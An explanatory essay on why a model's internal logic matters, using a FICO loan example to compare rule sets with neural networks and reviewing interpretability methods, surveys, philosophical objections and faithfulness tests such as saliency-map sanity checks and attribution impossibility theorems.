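# Why a model's internal logic matters for audits, fairness, privacy, causality, safety and liability

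## Black-box models, explanations and the two surveys

In machine learning, a computer works out a procedure from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting model is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as "refuse". Many models are accurate even though nobody has written down how they reach their outputs, and few people could follow the steps if they were written down. Interpretability is the ability to explain or present such a model in terms a human understands.

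Two surveys argued early on that this ability matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that people who can see how a model reaches its outputs can check it for qualities they cannot fully define or test, such as safety or the absence of discrimination. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, warned that companies were putting models they did not understand into cars, robots and medicine, and that these models may have picked up accidental patterns from their training data. The strength of their case depends on what a person can see in a model, so it helps to start with one small enough to print.

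### One loan application, two models

The credit-scoring company FICO released records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their house. Each record has 23 features (numbers such as the average age of the person's credit accounts) and a note of whether the person later fell 90 days behind on payments. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, ran a rule-learning algorithm on these data, rounded the thresholds that came out, and ended up with two rules. The model approves an applicant who meets either of them:

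- revolving debt (credit cards, for example) is at most 60% of the credit limit, more than 85% of the person's credit agreements have never been delinquent, the accounts are more than 48 months old on average, and there was no delinquency in the last 12 months;
- revolving debt is at most 40% of the limit, and nobody has made a credit inquiry about the person in the last 24 months.

Everyone else gets a refusal. The rules predict repayment correctly for 71% of the people in the data.

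An invented applicant has debt at 55% of her limit, a clean record on 90% of her agreements, accounts that average 40 months old, no recent delinquency, and a last credit inquiry 30 months ago. She fails the first rule on account age alone and the second on debt alone. A reader can see why she was refused, and that she could qualify by waiting about nine months or paying the debt down to 40%. An account of what would have to change for the output to change is called a counterfactual explanation. The reader can also see that only five of the 23 features ever make a difference for any applicant. But the two rules don't show why 48 months is the right threshold, who the misjudged 29% are, or whether account age is partly a proxy for the applicant's age.

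A neural network could process the same application instead. A small one might have 23 inputs, ten units in a middle layer and one output. Each middle unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The output unit does the same to the ten results and produces a probability of default. The network has 251 weights and constants in total, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the data.

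Anyone with the file can redo the arithmetic and get the network's exact answer, but the arithmetic doesn't give the applicant a usable reason. Account age enters through ten weights, and the effect of raising it depends on the other 22 features, so it isn't obvious that an older account helps. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that a model with no constraint on the direction of each feature's effect may rate a person with a longer credit history as riskier. They describe ordinary, fully connected networks as too complex to visualise.

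The complexity does bring some benefit, though less on these data than one might expect. Chen and colleagues trained twelve variants of a neural network on the FICO records, and these got between 67% and 73% of cases right, against 71% for rules from the same kind of algorithm that Hind and colleagues used. The networks were clearly better than the rules at ranking. Given a random defaulter and a random repayer, the networks scored the defaulter as riskier 75% to 80% of the time, the rules only 62%. But a transparent scoring model that the team built from ten readable sub-scores got 74% of cases right and ranked 81% of such pairs correctly. This result comes from one table of tidy numerical features. Photographs and text do not come as tables, and as Guidotti and colleagues note, people cannot apply the familiar readable models to them directly.

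### Black boxes, explanations and access

A model can be called a "black box" because it is secret or because it is too complex to understand. If a lender kept the two rules secret, they would be a black box to the applicant, although anyone could follow them. If the lender published all 251 numbers of the network, the network would still be a black box because of its complexity. In both cases people lack the model's internal logic, meaning the features, rules or computations that actually lead from an input to an output.

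An explanation can be global or local. A global explanation covers the whole model, as the two printed rules do. A local one covers a single output, for example that an applicant was refused because of account age and debt. The rule set needs no separate explainer because the model is its own explanation, and researchers call such models intrinsically interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognises three families of this kind: decision trees, rules, and linear models, which add up weighted features. But a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to understand than a network, so researchers usually measure complexity by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is rough.

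For other models people rely on post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after training. One common form is the surrogate model, a simple model that people train on the black box's answers rather than the repayment records, and then read in its place. The usual score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still reach those outputs for different reasons. Another form is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the Pisa group behind the 2018 survey, adds a practical distinction between model-agnostic methods, which work on any black box, and methods that work on only one type.

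Two more terms concern the inside of a network. Its parameters are the weights and constants, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input, such as the ten results in the middle layer, and they change with every applicant. A person with white-box access may inspect both. A person with black-box access may send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. (The phrase describes a permission and not the model, so an auditor can have black-box access to a perfectly readable rule set.)

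### Six tools

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots can all work with black-box access. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate around one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. In the paper's example, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

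SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output and divides that gap among the features. The division follows the Shapley value from game theory, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain with a company that has to share out its profit. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of colleagues, see how much the profit rises when that employee joins, and average the rises:

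$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here D is the full set of employees (or features), S is a group without employee i, and v(S) is the profit that S makes. With 23 features there are more than eight million groups, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. A model cannot run with a feature missing, so the software must substitute a stand-in value, and that choice affects the scores. In one of their examples, two equivalent models differ only in whether the code for "male" is 0 or 1. With zero as the stand-in, being male gets a score of 0 in one and −10 in the other.

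The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot, a global display, in 2001. To draw one for account age, an analyst sets everybody's account age to the same value, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for the next value. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) warns that the average can mislead when features interact. If older accounts help half the applicants and hurt the other half, the curve may be flat.

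Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering work on activations, so they need white-box access. The descriptions here follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it.

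A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. To deal with this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a much larger dictionary. They also call these entries "features" (in a different sense from the 23 features of a loan application) and try to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

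Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while the model runs. The vector can be, for example, the average activations on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. If adding this vector makes the model refuse more often, that is evidence that the vector's direction influences refusal, but it does not explain the whole mechanism.

### What the two surveys set out to do

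By 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in five years, but they criticised the standards researchers used to judge it. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and optimised within it. Both approaches relied on a sense of knowing interpretability when one sees it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a definition and some evidence.

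They treat interpretability largely as a means to other ends. A model should have qualities besides accuracy, which they call desiderata, and explanation may help people judge whether it has them. These include fairness (protected groups do not suffer discrimination), privacy (the method protects sensitive information in the data), usability and trust. Reliability and robustness mean that performance holds up when inputs or parameters vary. Causality means that a change the model predicts would also happen in the real system.

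Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim about this list is more careful than later retellings might suggest. Researchers have formal definitions for some kinds of fairness and privacy, and the two grant that work on those can flourish without interpretability. Explanation is useful when the goal is incomplete, meaning that nobody has written down everything they want. Even then, they say only that it can help in "qualitatively ascertaining" whether a desideratum holds.

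Their other contribution is a scheme for testing explanations, with three levels that differ in cost and in how much they prove:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the experimenter counts errors. The baseline to beat is how much an explanation written by another human helps.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a new input, or say what would have to change to get a different output.
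- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people at all, only a proxy such as the depth of a decision tree. It makes most sense once experiments with people have already validated the type of model in question.

In the loan example, most people given the two rules and a new applicant could predict the model's answer in a minute, but hardly anyone would try with 251 weights. Passing that test would not show that the rules help a loan officer spot discrimination, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim insist that the evaluation match the claim. They also suggested filling in a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, to discover what makes an explanation useful for a given job. They hypothesized that the answer would depend on factors such as the user's expertise and the time available.

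Guidotti and colleagues had the more practical aim of sorting a scattered literature so that a researcher with a particular black box could find a suitable method. They wrote shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, with its much-disputed provisions on explaining automated decisions, and they feared that a right to explanation would have no effect without the technology to provide explanations. They linked opacity to ethics, since models may inherit the prejudices in their data, and to safety in products such as self-driving cars and personalised medicine. They also linked it to industrial liability. A company that sells a product with a learned component is liable for what the component does, and they thought explanation would help the company validate the component before selling it and manage that liability.

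Their classification turns on what a person has to begin with and what they want to end up with.

| Problem | Starting point | What the method should produce | In the loan example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model explanation | A black box | A readable model that imitates it on all cases | A short rule list fitted to the network's answers |
| Outcome explanation | A black box and one case | Reasons for that output | "Account age and debt led to this refusal" |
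| Inspection | A black box | A picture or text that displays its behaviour | A partial dependence plot for account age |
| Transparent design | Training data only | A model that people can read from the start | The two rules |

LIME belongs in the second row. The survey sets aside whether the investigator may query the black box at will and whether the investigator knows all the features it uses, because it found too little work on either question. An outside auditor faces both from the start. The survey also reports that none of the work it covers included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation, which supports the complaint Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a year earlier.

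### From classifiers to language models

Both surveys mainly covered classifiers and similar predictors, which take a record and return a label or a score. Guidotti and colleagues define all four of their problems as special cases of classification. Doshi-Velez and Kim cover a wider range of systems and mention self-driving cars, but their standard example of a local explanation is the reason for rejecting a loan application. Models of this kind are still in use, and the same questions still apply to them.

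Much of the argument now concerns large language models, which fit the older vocabulary badly. A language model's input can be any text rather than a fixed list of 23 features, and it produces a long answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than a single label. Feature attribution can still identify the words in a prompt that mattered most, but as Barez and colleagues observe, it does not show what the model did with them. Most current methods for tracing the computation inside a language model explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to trace. Sparse autoencoders have also extracted millions of features from a model's activations, far more than anyone could inspect by hand, so researchers use other language models to describe them.

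The hope has stayed much the same. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how these models work makes them safer. They write that many studies rely on the "largely untested" assumption that it does.

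## Why testing outputs may not be enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim do have an argument for the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. People want some things from a system that they cannot fully quantify. Nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every confounding factor that could make a credit-scoring model discriminatory.
2. Training improves a model only on the measure someone chose, and testing covers only the cases and criteria someone thought of. Both therefore leave gaps.
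3. An explanation exposes the reasoning that leads to the model's outputs.
4. A person who sees the reasoning can judge whether it is sound, even by standards that nobody wrote down beforehand.

If all four hold, explanations can reveal faults that optimisation and testing miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one of several ways to do this.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had already started from them. The usual scores are calculated from only a model's predictions and the right answers, so a person who also asks for an interpretation presumably cares about something the scores leave out. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as good at picking productive staff, but usually can't optimise directly for ethics or legality. The other two premises are less certain because they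 depend on how good the explanation is and who reads it.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness, where people have not written down everything they want, from uncertainty. Someone who combines several estimates of a missile's location may be unsure where it is, but can calculate how unsure and reason formally with the result. An analyst can also quantify the variance caused by a small data set or a poor sensor, but incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size.

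Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, with a margin of error of five points. More repayment records will narrow the margin, but they won't address the possibility that account age is a proxy for the applicant's age if nobody at the lender has asked whether that is acceptable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which this kind of gap appears:

- A scientist wants knowledge, and since nobody can state completely what knowledge is, the best available request is for an explanation that the scientist can turn into it.
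- Engineers who care about safety cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, or flag every undesirable output in advance.
- A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. Even when a system has protections for specific groups, it may have biases that nobody considered. Nobody needs to intend gender bias in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in language software) for it to come in with the data and become apparent only afterwards.
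- The objective may be a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may compete, and people may have to settle the trade-off case by case.

The last of these fits the argument least well, because both goals may be fully specified. Someone still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, and reading the model does not settle that.

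People also don't need an explanation in two cases. The first is when unacceptable results have no significant consequences. The second is when researchers have studied a problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that people trust it despite its imperfections. The examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance can cause serious harm, so it must qualify under the second exception. This means that enough evidence from use can replace an explanation even where lives are at stake. Deciding how much evidence is enough requires statistics on safety records.

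### A rule that fires once in a million inputs

An invented example gives a sense of how wide the gap can be. A model takes 20 yes-or-no features, independent of each other and each split evenly between yes and no. One line in its list of rules produces a harmful output, and that rule fires only when all 20 features take particular values. One input in 2^20, or 1,048,576, meets the condition. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs will miss the rule with probability

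$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{20}}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99$$

Testing can miss a faulty rule that fires on slightly fewer than one in a million inputs. A tester would need about 3.1 million inputs for a 95% chance of triggering it. If 10,000 inputs produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is some 300 times the true rate. Yet a model that handles ten million cases a year will apply the rule about nine or ten times. The rule also has so little effect on accuracy that models with and without it can easily get equal test scores. Someone reading the model's list of rules would see it at once, because every rule is listed however rarely it fires.

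The example's main assumption is that someone can read the model. A neural network can produce the same behaviour with a single unit. That unit has a weight of +1 for each feature that must be "yes", −1 for each that must be "no", and a constant that keeps its output at zero unless every condition holds. A person with the file would see 21 numbers among thousands of others. Training would probably produce a less tidy version, perhaps spread over many units.

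Rule lists can also be too long for a reader to follow, as Lipton notes. Someone faced with 40,000 rules would end up reading only a sample of them, much as a tester tries only a sample of inputs. The reader also has to recognise that a rule is harmful, which is difficult if the features are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other features.

In other respects the example makes testing look weaker than it is. Twenty binary features allow only about a million inputs, so a computer can try them all. If the model had 60 features and the rule used 20 of them, trying every input at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. Random testing would still find the rule in the larger model after a few million runs, which take little compute. But someone or something has to recognise that an output is harmful, and if a doctor or lawyer has to judge each one, even 10,000 checks is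 a lot. Real features are also correlated, so a combination that would appear once in a million inputs if they were independent may be common in one town and absent from the next. Anyone who knows the combination can also trigger the rule on purpose.

Some of the faults that people can find by reading a model's rules are common. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without changing how they spend. Suppose the earlier applicant, whose debt stood at 55% of her limit, owes $11,000 on a limit of $20,000. If she gets the limit raised to $27,500, her ratio falls to 40% and she meets the second of the two printed rules (as long as the request does not count as a credit inquiry), though she is no better able to repay. A test on past records could easily miss this, because the people in those records were not responding to these rules. Anyone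 who reads the rules can spot the loophole, including applicants, so publishing the rules can help applicants exploit it.

### Can a reader judge the reasons?

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses several philosophers who deny that people need explanations of algorithms. One of them, Robbins, argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could program those considerations directly and would not need machine learning.

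Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down how to make it. Most people can tell whether someone drives well, or has identified a cat on the right basis, but nobody has managed to write exact rules for either, which is why people turned to machine learning. The reply seems right for cats and driving, but it works less well where no one knows the right considerations. If a model predicts disease from a pattern in scans that no doctor had noticed, a doctor who sees the pattern has little to judge it against.

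Durán and Jongsma dispute the premise that explanations reveal the model's reasoning. A separate tool produces the explanation of a black box, and users need grounds for trusting that tool. This seems to require an explanation of the tool, and so on without end. Buijsman separates two worries. The first, that the tool is itself a black box, is usually unfounded because many such tools involve no machine learning. The second is that the tool explains the model incorrectly. This is a real danger for surrogate models, but it doesn't start a regress, because people can check some explanations directly. For example, if a counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have been approved with debt at 40%, the lender can enter 40% and look at the output.

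An explanation can pass that check and still be incomplete. For example, a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that affected the output, may correctly highlight a shovel without showing whether the network responded to the shovel's colour, its shape or something else.

### Pursuing the goals directly

Lipton's main complaint is that people use "interpretability" to mean several things. The papers Lipton reviews present it as a way to gain trust, causal insight, transfer to new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. The properties meant to achieve these goals vary just as much. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether someone can prove that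 it will reach a unique solution. Lipton classes post hoc explanations separately because they often don't explain the model's mechanism.

A linear model with thousands of features can have algorithmic transparency without being simulatable, so showing that a model is "interpretable" in one sense may not help with a goal that depends on another. Finding the one-in-a-million rule requires reading the whole model, and a true explanation of one loan refusal would not help. For some goals, interpretability may be unnecessary. Lipton notes that if trust just means confidence that the model will perform well, sufficient accuracy is enough.

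Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept most of this criticism and suggest that researchers treat their methods like medical diagnostics. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. A team would start with a narrow question, such as whether an image model detects tennis rackets by looking for the player, then establish that ordinary diagnostics don't answer it, and only then test whether an interpretability method does. The second step matters because, in an experiment they cite on teams of people and AI, simply showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods.

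Krishnan, in "Against Interpretability" (2020), goes further and argues that people should pursue the underlying goals without reference to interpretability. Buijsman's account goes through them one at a time:

- To justify believing a model's outputs, people can rely on its reliability. Some well-respected theories of knowledge hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons.
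- Against discrimination, people can examine outcomes and training data, with the help of fairness measures and artificial test sets. Krishnan allows that interpretability may be "one tool among many" here.
- When people have to weigh a model's output against their own judgement, it helps to know which indicators the model tracks. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different indicators, their agreement is independent support. If they used the same ones, it isn't. People can find out which indicators a model uses by testing it and studying its training data, without following its steps.

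Krishnan leaves room for interpretability in scientific discovery, and in winning public acceptance where society won't tolerate opaque models.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's concession about formal definitions of fairness and privacy is some of the best evidence for this position. Differential privacy, for instance, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a method produces. A proof about the training procedure can establish that limit without anyone inspecting the model. So each time researchers turn a vague aim into a good definition, the argument from incompleteness applies to fewer cases.

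It still covers the faults that nobody has thought to define. Krishnan's alternatives require someone to specify what to test for. A fairness measure needs groups to compare, and someone building an artificial test set has to decide what to vary. They would all miss the harmful rule with 20 conditions unless somebody already suspected it. This is probably where Krishnan differs most from Doshi-Velez and Kim, and the disagreement depends on how often serious faults are ones that nobody suspected.

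Buijsman adds two cases where substitutes for reasons look weaker than the reasons themselves. A separate program can flag an unusual input, but the flag does not show whether the model handled that input sensibly. And when two people reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, they ask each other why, and a list of the facts each used would not settle who was right. But Buijsman suspects it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why a model produced an output.

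Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Understanding may be valuable in itself, and interpretability may be useful for many purposes, as money is. People can describe everything they want to buy without mentioning money, but they would still be foolish to go without it. The comparison shows that Krishnan's conclusion doesn't follow from the premise that the goals can be stated separately, but it doesn't establish that interpretability is as widely useful as money, which Lipton's distinctions give some reason to doubt.

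### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors routinely rely on treatments they can't explain. Alex John London, whose argument Buijsman also discusses, points out that clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while the reason for its effect remained uncertain. Randomised trials provide the best grounds for using such drugs. Relying on theory has led doctors into serious mistakes. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they expected that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concludes that people should likewise choose algorithms on tested performance, whether or not anyone understands them.

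Buijsman objects to comparing diagnostic models with drugs, because a model aids or replaces a decision, and people can and often do get reasons for decisions. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example that it helped patients with similar symptoms and that trials support it. Buijsman argues that London's own examples of failed treatments support this objection. Doctors chose those treatments for bad reasons, so judging a choice partly depends on knowing the reasons behind it. The objection is limited, however, because patients may trust a doctor for her good record rather than her reasons, and Buijsman concedes that London could rebuild the argument on that basis.

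The strength of London's case also depends on the kind of failure. A trial measures average results among the people who took part. If a diagnostic model has a one-in-a-million fault, a trial with 10,000 patients will almost certainly miss it, and the model may still be the best choice for patients as a group. People accept the same risk with drugs, whose rarest side effects often appear only after approval. Average results are a poorer guide when one failure could be catastrophic, or when someone could trigger a failure deliberately.

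A trial is also weaker evidence about a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the trial. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises and that clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. An application-grounded trial, the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for, could settle that claim by London's own standard.

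### Are people any easier to read?

Lipton observes that humans are not simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent, and that the reasons people give are post hoc explanations. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by Zerilli and colleagues, reviews evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too, and argues that machines are held to a double standard. They worry that regulators overestimate how much anyone can learn about a human decision and then demand more than that from machines.

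In experiments on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photos and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a justification for an algorithm's decision should cite beliefs, aims and practical reasons, as people do with each other, and need not describe the tool's "architectural innards". *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) notes that a hiring committee likewise reports that a candidate's references were unconvincing, without giving neural details about its members.

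Giving a reason can change what a person does next. People whom experimenters had deceived into defending a face kept choosing it when they were later shown the same faces again. A manager who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less can expect criticism for inconsistency, and so has a motive to stick to the stated reason. A surrogate model's list of reasons does not constrain the network it describes in this way. Machines also break down in ways that practical reasons do not cover. If a fault lies in a technical detail of the design, an engineer needs to know about the design.

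*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three further reasons to examine algorithms more closely than people. An algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, which creates patterns that outsiders can verify. Lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. And a numerical score, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, allows exact tests of what would have changed the result. The paper then proposes a right to test algorithms without disclosure of their internals. This would help an applicant who wants to know what caused a refusal, but it would be much less useful to an auditor looking for a harmful rule that has not yet affected a decision.

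The comparison with people can also favour machines. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes judges as the black boxes and argues that biased algorithms are much easier to fix than judges, whose rulings higher courts typically review with deference. But the algorithms it discusses are simple, public risk scores, so their advantage depends on the transparency in dispute. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque decisions can threaten the autonomy of the people affected whether a person or a machine makes them, so a demand for transparency on those grounds applies the same standard to both.

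In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli classes humans with deep neural networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow, even if a formal description exists. But he considers only explanations that justify a decision to the people concerned, and he accepts that deeper ones are sometimes necessary. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) also focus on justification, arguing that showing why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest it than opening the algorithm to scrutiny. Neither position solves the problem of the rule with 20 conditions. Until that rule fires, it produces no decision to justify, and every explanation the model's users have received may have been adequate.

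## Whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can help with the goals discussed so far only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the model's output, and if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that explanations often fail one or the other.

### What fidelity measures

Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as something people can understand that is also an "accurate proxy" for the model. They score the proxy by its fidelity, treating the black box's outputs as the right answers.

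Suppose a lender's network has decided 10,000 applications, and one of its rules turned 200 approvals into refusals. A surrogate that reproduces everything except this rule agrees with the network on 9,800 applications, so its fidelity is 98%. If all 200 applicants live in a district that sent in 400 applications, fidelity in that district is only 50%. Anyone who calculated fidelity for the district separately would notice, but they would need a reason to pick that district. A surrogate that left out the one-in-a-million rule described earlier would score 99.9999% even if tested on every possible input.

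Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity, one that matches a black box on every case, can mislead people about whether to trust the model. This happens because features can be correlated. Suppose everyone in the data from one postcode belongs to a certain ethnic group, and nobody from elsewhere does. A network that rejects people by ethnicity and a surrogate that rejects them by postcode will then give identical answers. Their answers will differ only when that correlation breaks, for example because someone moves into or out of the postcode.

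The opposite mistake is also possible. COMPAS is a proprietary score that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the news organisation ProPublica found race to be important in an approximation to COMPAS and wrongly took this as evidence about COMPAS itself. The paper adds that it remains unclear how far COMPAS depends on race.

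To tell a model that uses postcode from one that uses ethnicity, someone has to change one feature while holding the other fixed and see whether the output changes. Most of the better tests of explanations are versions of this experiment.

### Randomisation checks

Explanations of image models are often saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most. A map makes no predictions, so it has no fidelity score, and people have often judged maps by eye. If a network recognises a bird and the map highlights the bird, the map looks right.

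*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. The first test computes a map for a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains what it learned should have changed a great deal.

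Their second test randomises the data. They shuffle the labels on the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can do only by memorising them. The network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, also passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did a hybrid of it and GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomised. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird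 remained through several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps from the methods that failed with the output of an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the picture without using a model or training data. The two look strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may easily take it as evidence that the network was responding to the bird.

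Passing these checks doesn't make a map correct. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps, with no correlation between pixels, easily get high scores. It also shows that randomising the upper layers tends to preserve strong signals from the lower layers, so even a good map should change only partly. Failing the checks is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as plain gradients did. The checks are best for catching methods whose maps don't depend on the model for the task at hand, and they are a poor way to rank the other methods.

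### What attribution scores leave open

Because SHAP scores are defined mathematically, we can prove results about what a reader can learn from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have got alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to prefer them.

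A hypothetical network that predicts default risk from account age alone illustrates the difficulty. It gives an applicant whose accounts average 40 months old a 30% risk of default, against an average of 20% for all applicants. Because account age is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be +10 points. The applicant can't use that score to work out whether her predicted risk would fall if she waited a few months. The network's risk curve could slope either way at 40 months and still average 20%, because the average also depends on its predictions for everyone else.

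The general proof works the same way. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score, and there is a model with exactly that behaviour and exactly that score, because the model can be adjusted far from the applicant until the score comes out right. So take a reader who uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about local behaviour, for example "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the reader's worst-case chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

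$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 50% on each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem applies only to classes of models that are flexible in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so one could object that training rarely produces such networks. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and measured how the networks actually behaved when features varied by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method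 did well on the images, and there was no way to know beforehand which method would work.

What does work is asking the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate L as the feature changes. To find out whether it moves by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, try n random values in that range. This raises no false alarms, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

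$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This is practical for ten pixels of a watermark, but not for a whole photograph.

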